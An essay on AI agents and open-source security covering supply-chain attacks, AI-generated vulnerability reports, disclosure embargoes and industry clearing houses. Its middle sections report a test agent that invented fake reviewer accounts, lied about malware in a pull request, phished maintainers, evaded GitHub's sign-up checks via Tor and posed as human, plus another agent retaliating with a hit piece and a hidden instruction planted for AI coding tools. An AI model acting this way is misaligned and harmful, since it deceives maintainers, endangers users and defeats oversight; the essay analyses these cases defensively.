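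The malicious change in the TanStack attack listed "claude" as its author. Anyone can enter a false name in that field, and Linsley concluded that the attacker had made this one up. In October, LiteLLM's attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models. Those keys are valuable to anyone who wants to run models at someone else's expense, so the theft doesn't show that the attacker was an AI agent. The attackers may have used AI to write their malware, but the finished code wouldn't necessarily show it.

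An earlier campaign is a clearer example of an attack by an AI agent. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for weaknesses in their automated build processes and exploited the ones it found. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account stole credentials with permission to change code. Genkin's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (2026) found that it ran its own commands in at least six projects. GitHub has since removed the account.

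According to StepSecurity, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The account is the only source for the claim about the model, and its operator had an interest in attracting attention. StepSecurity documented five different techniques in the attacks. That variety fits an agent that adapts to each target, but someone could also have written a script with five prepared attacks. Pillar Security found that the account regularly fetched content from a private file, so its operator could have changed its instructions during the campaign. An AI agent probably carried out the attacks, but it is unclear how independently it worked.

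The hackerbot-claw campaign may also have led to the LiteLLM attack. Akamai reports that TeamPCP broke into Trivy on March 19 with a token stolen about three weeks earlier through a weakness in Trivy's automated processes. The theft falls within the campaign, whose targets included Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. An AI agent may therefore have stolen the first credential in the chain, even if TeamPCP didn't operate the agent and used ordinary malware afterwards. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), dated March 1, warned about hackerbot-claw, but the stolen token still worked 18 days later.

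## AI agents posing as software contributors

The hackerbot-claw account exploited weaknesses in projects' automated processes. An agent can also target maintainers by offering them code that looks useful. In May 2026, maintainers of an installer for the Fedora operating system accepted changes from an AI agent and shipped some of them. In July, the owner of myNetwork, the program that Sinan Can Demir was trying to protect, rejected malware from an agent that had invented two people to promote it.

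### How strangers earn trust

Maintainers can rarely check who a contributor is, so they rely on indirect signs. They put more trust in accounts with years of accepted changes and in changes that several people have read. A comment from a satisfied user also gives some reassurance, especially if it is the only comment. These shortcuts assume that different accounts belong to different people.

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to stop one participant from posing as many in a network whose members know one another only through messages. Even if members make each identity solve a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for an hour, a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. Everyone also has to solve the puzzles at the same time, because otherwise one computer can solve them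 one after another and pass as any number of members.

Vouching has a similar weakness. If a group admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, an attacker who gets *q* false identities in can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions. For most open-source projects, the closest thing to such an authority is GitHub, which gives an account to almost anyone with an email address.

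For a long time, the work of posing as a trustworthy contributor gave software projects some protection, as the backdoor in XZ Utils shows. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to Lasse Collin, the unpaid volunteer who maintained it. The next year, other unfamiliar accounts complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control, which he did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems.

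Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same person wrote the complaints. The patches were real work, and the attacker had to keep contributing for more than two years. At three hours a week, two years comes to about 300 hours. Maintaining ten such identities would take one person about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, while an AI agent could maintain all ten at once.

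### The discussion on myNetwork

In the July case, an AI agent using the account miraholt31 offered myNetwork a bug fix that also contained a dropper, a small program that downloads malware. Demir publicly warned the maintainer not to merge it. *Incident Report*, partly reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that miraholt31 denied that the code downloaded or ran anything. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent also altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing.

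Then a second account, lbrandt-dev, joined in. *AI开小号骗人，被大学生抓包了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, describes the account's persona as Lena Brandt, an engineer from Germany who said she had checked the code herself and saw no risk. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification." A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it had planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated. This reply gave readers a reason to change their minds, whereas the bots in LiteLLM's thread had only buried the discussion.

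Demir began to doubt himself, which would have been reasonable if the second reviewer had been real. Suppose he was 80 percent sure that the code was malicious, and that a competent reviewer approves 10 percent of malicious code and 90 percent of safe code. That reviewer's approval should lower his confidence to about 31 percent. But if the attacker can produce an approval whenever one is needed, malicious code always gets one, and his confidence should be about 82 percent, almost unchanged. Demir had no way to check whether Lena Brandt existed, so he could not tell whether her comment was strong evidence or worthless.

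But he could check the code, so he ran it in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. SC Media places this test after the replies that made him doubt, while *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's account for the security company Socket, places it before he warned the maintainer. He may have tested the code both times.

Running the code let the agent briefly execute commands inside Demir's container, but it didn't get out or obtain any credentials. If he had run the code on his ordinary desktop, the agent might have reached his files and passwords. A test like this can show that code is malicious, but a clean result would not have shown that this code was safe, because the agent tried three versions of its malware and wrote some of the code to stay inactive during a project's automatic checks.

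The maintainer, whose username is ancaferro, confirmed that the pull request contained a dropper and closed it. The agent had also emailed ancaferro and another developer under invented names to try to infect their machines and steal a GitHub login that would let it merge the code itself. Two of its five file transfers carried malware, and AISI, the UK institute testing the agent, could not establish whether anyone opened them. With a stolen login, the agent could have merged the malware even if Demir had won the argument.

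### What the readers saw and what the institute saw

The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and was tasked with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It wrongly concluded that a machine on that network downloaded software from ancaferro's project. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 1 of 35 runs.

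Those rates come from tests under unusual conditions, with open internet access and no misuse filters, which AISI chose to measure the most the models could do. The faulty task description affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

Readers of the public thread could see the malware, the edits and two accounts with suspiciously similar views, but not that one agent controlled both accounts, was also sending emails and was working from a government laboratory. AISI had a full record, but nobody was reading it while the agent worked. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then opened the agent's records, found the malicious pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

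Demir found the malware and posted a public warning, but he did not know who was behind it and had no way of knowing whom to tell. Monitoring led AISI to its own agent without any help from his warning. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent used Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. The agent's false identities helped expose it, because getting around the checks produced the traffic that set off the alert.

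Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was that nobody was monitoring the agents. A criminal's agent would have no responsible operator to monitor it. GitHub would then be best placed to spot such agents, because it can compare how and when accounts signed up, which maintainers can't. GitHub did suspend one account that the agents had used, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

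Gooding contrasts the case with a separate test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, where no maintainer had to approve it. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the attack against simulated targets and found that Mythos 5 often continued even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. In 100 new simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement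 is real.

### The changes that Fedora accepted

Fedora is a free, Linux-based operating system. Brockmeier (2026), in LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, reports that in May a Fedora developer discovered an "allegedly rogue" agent at work in the project. It had reassigned bug reports, made up unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, the Fedora installer. Some outside projects whose software Fedora uses had also accepted the agent's pull requests.

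One of the agent's fixes to Anaconda was wrong, and a maintainer objected to it. The agent replied with one generated justification after another until the maintainer gave in and merged the fix. It's FOSS reports that the Anaconda team later reverted the change, but that two related pull requests had already shipped in version 45.5.

The Anaconda maintainer had a harder job than ancaferro in one respect. Anyone can run a dropper in a container and watch it download something, but a maintainer who rejects a faulty repair has to understand why it is faulty and keep explaining this to a contributor who never gets tired. The Context (2026) argues that the threat of sending work back for revision is useful only against contributors who fear rejection and a damaged reputation, which agents don't. It also cites a maintainer who bans AI contributions and admits that what really works is having few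 enough contributions to discuss each one at length.

The developer caught the agent by looking beyond any single pull request. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs in packages it didn't maintain, and had closed some reports with comments that more or less repeated what the reporter had written. A beginner might do either once, but the account's whole history suggested a machine, and no individual maintainer was likely to see that history. Fedora then withdrew the account's group privileges and cleaned up after it.

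It is less clear who was responsible. The developer first wrote to the account's owner as if he were a well-meaning contributor whose AI tool needed closer supervision. The owner said that someone had compromised his credentials. It's FOSS treats this as fact, but it seems to rest on his word. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter responding to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* called the incident an early experiment in an XZ-style attack, with an agent building trust under a real contributor's name. That is possible, but a badly supervised agent would explain the same facts, and an attacker who hoped to win trust quietly would have had little reason to annoy people all over the bug tracker. "Questionable" code is not necessarily malicious, so it remains uncertain whether anyone intended harm or whether any users were harmed.

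If someone did take over the account, they immediately gained a real person's standing in Fedora, whereas Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn standing in XZ Utils.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

A project could require existing members to vouch for anyone who wants to contribute. This would have stopped miraholt31, whom nobody knew. Debian, another volunteer-run operating system, has long asked prospective members to get their cryptographic keys signed by existing ones, often in person.

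To deal with Douceur's objection, a project can limit how often members vouch for newcomers. Suppose each newcomer needs two sponsors and each member may sponsor one newcomer a year. An attacker with two false members then has three after a year, four after two years and six after three, instead of an unlimited number at once. A project can also suspend sponsors whose newcomers turn out to be attackers. But this makes members reluctant to sponsor anyone they don't know well, which puts people without connections, such as Demir, at a disadvantage. According to 字母榜, he had applied for more than 20 internships without a satisfactory result and was contributing to open-source projects to improve his résumé. Vouching also would not have kept out Jia Tan, because Collin himself would have been the sponsor.

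Identity checks make each extra account harder to create, and even weak ones seem to help a little. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 didn't complete the attack in the simulated scenarios, it mostly cited practical barriers. In one example, it could neither get an email account nor pass the test that GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. Other models mostly cited harm or the limits of their task, but a project can't choose which model an attacker uses.

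Stronger checks, such as passports, would exclude contributors who lack suitable documents or who would be in danger under their real names. Volunteer projects are poorly suited to storing such documents, so GitHub or a government would probably have to store them. And if the Fedora account's owner is telling the truth, the account would have passed a passport check even though someone else was using it.

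Limits on newcomers are easier to introduce. A project might allow a new account only one open pull request at a time, or require it to wait 30 days before opening its first. AISI's tests lasted four days, so a 30-day wait would have blocked miraholt31's pull request, though the agent might have chosen another project. A patient attacker can also create accounts long before using them. The wait would delay honest beginners by a month too, and some of them won't come back.

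It makes more sense to restrict who can change the code but let anyone post warnings, with a private channel for warnings that an attacker might try to drown out. If myNetwork had barred newcomers from commenting as well as from contributing, it could have silenced the person who raised the alarm.

Several projects ask contributors to be open about AI instead. Fedora already required this before the agent arrived. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) reports that contributors must disclose AI tools when a significant part of a contribution is unchanged AI output. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), Brian Proffitt of Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, describes "human speed bumps", which are forms that ask whether AI wrote a patch and, if so, what the prompt was. He wants transparency and isn't trying to block anyone. Honest newcomers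 lose a minute or two, but an attacker can lie, and an agent may never mention the rule to its owner. Projects don't agree on how far to go, and LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 12, 2026* (2026) reported that Debian had shelved a vote on whether to allow AI-assisted contributions at all.

AI reviewers could help with the work, as Claude helped Demir. Fedora's quality team had begun trying this in the spring, and *CI and LLM review on Fedora Forge with Forgejo Actions* describes how to have a language model automatically review each pull request. But most of the pull requests flagged would come from honest people. Suppose one pull request in a thousand is malicious, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 pull requests, it catches 9 of the 10 malicious ones and flags about 200 harmless ones, or about 22 for each malicious one it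 catches. This is tolerable if maintainers treat a flag as a reason to look again. If they close flagged pull requests automatically, newcomers will suffer most, because they have no record that would make a maintainer doubt the flag.

An attacker can also target the reviewer. In an issue on another of ancaferro's projects, myPhotos, the July agent hid an instruction for AI coding tools to download and run a script. The instruction was invisible to people reading the page but was included in the text a tool would fetch. Demir found it while investigating the pull request. An AI reviewer should therefore work in isolation, without passwords or permission to merge, and it is safer to give it the code without the surrounding discussion.

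None of this would have protected the Anaconda maintainer from an opponent who kept replying. A project could set a limit, such as closing a pull request after two unsuccessful rounds of objections unless a second maintainer wants to take it up. Honest newcomers would then get less teaching, and the project would lose a few good changes along with the bad ones. Maintainers who refuse a change can also face retaliation. Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, requires a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is by a volunteer maintainer who enforced that rule in February by closing an agent's pull request. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Projects could shield their volunteers somewhat by issuing refusals in the project's name.

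## Software maintainers and the flood of flaws found by AI

A maintainer can close an unwanted pull request, but an accurate report of a security flaw is much harder to dismiss because an attacker may find the same flaw. In 2026, AI tools began finding real flaws faster than many maintainers could fix them, and some projects stopped trying to keep those flaws secret.

### How finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret

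Most people who find a security flaw follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, usually with a reproducer, which is code or steps that trigger the problem. Everyone who knows about the flaw then agrees to keep it secret for a period called an embargo. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and release it. The finder publishes the details after users have had time to install the fix.

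According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders usually publish 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the maintainers finish early. The Linux kernel's limit is much shorter. According to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, its developers will normally hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 if the flaw is unusually serious.

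Reporting a flaw privately and waiting for a fix is safe only if no attacker finds the flaw before users have the fix. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) point out in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that this practice has suited the pace of human researchers for 25 years. An attacker can now run the same AI tools as the finder, so every day spent waiting for a reply, a patch or an update gives the attacker another chance to find the flaw.

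### curl's two floods

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, estimates that up to 30 billion copies of it are in use. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which he described the first flood of AI-generated reports of flaws. The curl project paid $500 to $10,000 for a genuine flaw, depending on its severity, and language models let people try for the money with almost no effort.

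In May 2025, for example, someone reported a flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's basic protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function the report described did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it. By early 2026, as few as one report in 30 described a real security flaw.

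Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, though they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public only partly worked. In January 2026 he gave up on the bounty, which closed on February 1.

By April the worthless reports were no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). He put the share that described real vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent, roughly the same as before AI. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters seemed to have used AI.

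Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change. In early February, Stenberg had seen little sign that it was helping. AI models also improved that spring, and curl moved its reporting to a different website and then back.

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If 15 percent of reports describe real vulnerabilities, one report a day comes to about 55 vulnerabilities a year, which fits Stenberg's April forecast of close to 50. The team still has to answer the other 310 reports, and a long, competent report about a harmless bug can take longer to dismiss than an obvious fake. Stenberg was working more than he ever had, and his wife told him she was concerned. He wrote that the team could have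 ignored the reports but didn't because "we feel a responsibility, we have a conscience."

Every vulnerability that people had found in curl over the past few years was of low or medium severity, apart from one in October 2023. But the team can't tell how severe a flaw is without checking it.

Other projects had similar experiences. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web depends on, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. At two hours each, those messages take about 140 hours a month, which is almost a full-time job.

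Reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports were sound. But in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. Maintainers spent their time pointing reporters to fixes from weeks earlier. Much of this extra work arose because the list was kept private to protect users, so reporters couldn't see what others had already sent.

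### Project Glasswing

AI companies have also added to the flood. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin runs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. OpenAI followed with Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, programs that let selected organizations use its models to look for flaws.

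By May 22, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated high or critical in severity, and 90.6 percent were real. But Anthropic had told maintainers about only about 530 flaws of that severity, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

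Most of the findings were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September, according to the company's public ledger, about one in ten of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those roughly 2,500, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

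Garrity also found that Claude exaggerated the severity of flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Inflated ratings waste time, because maintainers rely on severity to decide what to fix first. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took his figures from Anthropic's records.

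In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding the details, because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, but outsiders then can't check its claims. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) proposes a partial solution: publishing anonymized totals that show what kinds of flaws the models find, how much each one costs to find and how often the company is in touch with maintainers.

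Organizations that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Both figures count verified flaws, which have not necessarily been fixed.

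The same article cites Garrity's finding that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Most of the flaws may be hard to exploit, or users may have installed the fixes in time. Attackers may also have exploited others without anyone noticing.

### Why embargoes fail

If other people find a particular flaw independently of one another at an average rate *r*, the chance that it stays secret for a time *T* is *e*^(−*rT*). At one discovery a year, the flaw stays secret through a 90-day embargo about 78 percent of the time. At one discovery every ten days, it stays secret through a 14-day embargo only about 25 percent of the time, and almost never through a 90-day embargo.

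Older estimates of *r* were low. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of a collection of secret flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15 to 20 percent for a different set of flaws. Even at 20 percent a year, a 90-day embargo would have held about 95 percent of the time. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they were made long before language models could find serious flaws.

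In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026), the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that different groups were now reporting the same flaw within a few days, before his colleagues could merge a fix. Another participant, Clemens Lang, was also seeing duplicates during embargoes. According to the kernel's documentation, several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day.

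Nobody seems to have measured *r* properly for flaws found with AI. Maintainers' accounts may overstate it, because duplicates are more memorable than flaws that only one person finds. The kernel is also scanned far more than most software, so its rate is probably higher than an obscure library's. And the formula assumes a steady rate, but many people may scan the same code in the week a better model comes out, so anyone who finds a flaw with that model that week should expect others to find it too.

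A finder who waits months to report flaws also runs a greater risk that someone else will find them in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had already patched before the company reported them.

### Dirty Frag

Embargoes can also fail because someone works out the secret from public clues, a risk the formula leaves out. This happened with Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. One had been exploitable since 2017 and the other since 2023.

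According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026), the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim contacted the kernel's security team on April 30 about flaws in the kernel. Following common kernel practice, Kim published a fix but told only a closed group of engineers why it mattered. This embargo remained in place even after another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did. Then someone else noticed the public fix, realized what it was for and made that public.

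On May 8, Kim announced that the embargo was over and published the full details at the request of the maintainers of Linux distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install). The distributions had no patches ready. Administrators could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but this could break encrypted connections between networks. Microsoft saw a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or a similar flaw called Copy Fail.

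It is unclear whether the person who recognized the fix used AI, but AI makes such fixes much easier to recognize. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to release fixes faster. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview built exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, at about $2,000 each. By November, the hackers behind exploit_agent had automated the whole process.

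### The kernel's new rule

On May 6, Torvalds proposed treating security flaws in the Linux kernel as public if people found them with fairly standard AI tools, since anyone else with the same tools could find them too. Kroah-Hartman agreed two days later, and by May 17 the kernel documentation included a rule that anyone who uses AI to find a bug "must treat it as public" but should keep the reproducer private. An older version of the documentation already made a similar exception for flaws that anyone could find with a common scanning tool.

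The kernel's developers revised the procedure again in late November or early December. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that reporters now send the fix and a description of it to the public mailing lists, without saying how to exploit the flaw. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. Because the fix is public, it goes through automated tests and additional reviewers that a private fix would miss. The maintainers will probably drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer their questions within seven days, so reporters now have to do some of the work.

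Other maintainers also seem to doubt that embargoes are worthwhile for flaws found by AI, according to Coopersmith's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). They include the teams behind BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses.

The kernel's exception may soon cover almost every report. Stenberg thinks nearly all reports to curl now involve AI, and the same may be true of reports to the kernel. Reporters who want an embargo can also deny having used AI, as curl's reporters learned to do.

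### The case for keeping embargoes

In *Documentation*, Peisach (2026) replied to Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman that a flaw anyone *could* find is still unknown to most people until someone draws attention to it. Publishing it before a patch exists also alerts attackers who would never have looked for it. Peisach thought that Dirty Frag had received needless publicity, including its own web address, while users had no patch. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since any program contains a finite number of bugs. That seems optimistic, because developers keep adding new ones; Stenberg notes that curl gains flaws from new features and even from bug fixes.

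The 25 percent figure understates the main objection, because the formula counts every rediscovery as a failure, while many people who rediscover a flaw will report it, as Chen did. If one finder in ten is an attacker and the flaw is found once every ten days, a 14-day embargo keeps it from attackers about 87 percent of the time, and a 90-day embargo about 41 percent. One in ten is a guess, and a single attacker can do a lot of damage, but these numbers support a short embargo over either a long one or none.

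The best policy also depends on which AI models can find the flaw. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may stay secret for much longer than one that any chatbot could find. AI companies' safeguards can keep some attackers from using the best models. The Hacker News reports that in one evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for users without special access. But attackers can turn to other companies' models, and Anthropic expected in May that many developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

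The kernel's December procedure gives up most of the secrecy but still withholds the reproducer, the part that would help an unskilled attacker most. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly an AI agent can write an exploit from the fix. If it takes hours, hiding the reproducer protects only users who install the fix within hours, and many large organizations take a month or more.

### Four clearing houses

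In May and June 2026, industry groups announced four clearing houses so that companies would not each have to handle the same flaws. The US government followed in July with a program called Gold Eagle.

The Linux Foundation runs Akrites, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. As Infosecurity Magazine describes the plan, a member submits a flaw with a proposed patch. A shared response team tests both, uses a language model to spot duplicates and sets an embargo that follows the affected project's policy. Engineers then send the patch to the project's maintainers for review, and Akrites publishes the details after the embargo ends.

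Akrites also promises to fix critical packages that nobody maintains. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, estimates that between 16 and 40 percent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. The usual disclosure process doesn't work for these projects, because anyone who finds a flaw has no maintainer to report it to.

The Athena coalition began when two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told the software company Chainguard that AI models were finding more flaws than they could fix. Members pool the flaws they discover. Chainguard patches them privately and gives members the repaired versions before anyone outside the coalition knows about the flaws. Members that run networks or security services can also start blocking attacks, which helps when no patch is ready. The coalition then coordinates disclosure with the original projects.

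IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell Lightwell to large companies, many of which run old versions of software that they can't easily replace. When a customer reports a flaw in the version it uses, Red Hat writes a fix for that version, checks with the project that the fix is acceptable, and sends the customer a finished package. OSERA does something similar for a group of banks, which share the cost of repairing old versions.

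| Clearing house | Who writes the fix | Who receives it first | Progress by early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The member that reports the flaw, with help from shared engineers | Everyone, when the project releases it | Thousands of reports, about 30 percent of them duplicates |
| Athena | Chainguard | Members, before disclosure | More than 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July |
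| Lightwell | Red Hat | Customers | Two services, with the premium one open only to founding partners |
| OSERA | Its own engineers and contractors | Member banks | Patches for four Java frameworks and a trial at three banks |

OSERA's result is the smallest, but it is the clearest evidence of finished work. Chainguard didn't say how many of Athena's 40,000 flaws it had fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites was still testing its software in August, and public results since then are hard to find.

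If 30 percent of reports are duplicates, a clearing house that removes them still leaves maintainers with about 700 of every thousand reports. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from the patches. Robinson hopes for dozens to hundreds of patches a day, which maintainers would then have to review.

Maintainers disagree about how good AI-written patches are. Stenberg said in February that they were never good. Zemlin reported in April that Kroah-Hartman, who had been skeptical, found some of them "pretty good." The Hacker News warns that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

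### Who is protected first

The most obvious objection to Athena, Lightwell and OSERA is that paying members get protection before the public does. Supporters can reply that members found many of the flaws and paid for the repairs, and that other users get fixes they might otherwise never have had. IBM also offers Lightwell Network, the less exclusive of its two services, free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nongovernmental organizations and think tanks.

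Protecting members early does not harm the public if the maintainers are already working on the public fix, but it does if a clearing house delays reporting the flaw to them to keep its members ahead. The clearing houses could show whether this is happening by publishing, for each flaw, the dates on which members received a fix, the maintainers received a report and the public received a release.

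Early versions can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who has both the repaired package and the public one can compare them, much as someone did with Kim's public fix. More people can do this as more members install the repaired package.

A clearing house also collects thousands of secret flaws in one place. Akrites acknowledges in its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that an undisclosed flaw in a popular package is "in effect, a weapon." It responds that dozens of companies already hold these flaws separately, and that every additional holder makes a leak more likely.

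That answer is only partly convincing. If 20 companies hold the same flaw and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18 percent. A clearing house would cut that to 1 percent only if it were the sole holder, but the companies that found the flaw still know about it, so the clearing house becomes a twenty-first holder. It reduces the risk if it gets the flaw fixed sooner, or if companies stop searching for flaws that another member has already reported. A break-in at the clearing house could also expose every member's flaws instead of just one company's.

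Critics also wonder whose software will count as critical. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that a library a bank never notices might be essential to an AI company, and that Akrites could mainly protect the software its founders use. Its planned workflow gives some grounds for this worry, since members decide which issues come first and reports from Lightwell and Athena take priority. Boris Cipot of Black Duck Software warned that Akrites would become a bottleneck if reports grew faster than its staff. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock thought independent maintainers would walk away from anything that looked like oversight.

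So far, the clearing houses have promised much more than they have delivered. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that it is "much easier to spin up a community project and promote it" than to handle disclosures at scale. Robinson is more optimistic, but he pointed out that after earlier scares such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, people got together, fixed things and moved on. Most of the clearing houses were only a few months old when Garrity and Robinson spoke, too new to judge fairly.

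### Why a members' club can pay for repairs

A fix for open-source software is normally a public good, so the companies that need it have the same reason to free ride as banks that share indicators. A club avoids this problem by reserving something for its members, such as an early version of the fix or a fix for old software, so a bank that wants it has to join. Volunteers can't easily do the same, because anyone may download their work.

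Members can also bring far more labor than a lone maintainer. Akrites requires each member to pay a fee and provide one to ten engineers, so 20 members would supply 20 to 200 people. Stenberg says the median open-source project has one maintainer.

A club can also sign contracts. OSERA's suppliers agree to maintain a patched version for 12 or 24 months, which few volunteers could promise. The Linux kernel's security team can't sign a nondisclosure agreement, because it isn't a formal body.

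The drawback is that a club depends on its members having an advantage over everyone else. If that advantage is early access, the club has a reason to make the public wait longer. Selling fixes for old versions causes less conflict, because the public fix for the current version doesn't have to wait, and a bank that can't upgrade will still pay for a fix that works on its old version.

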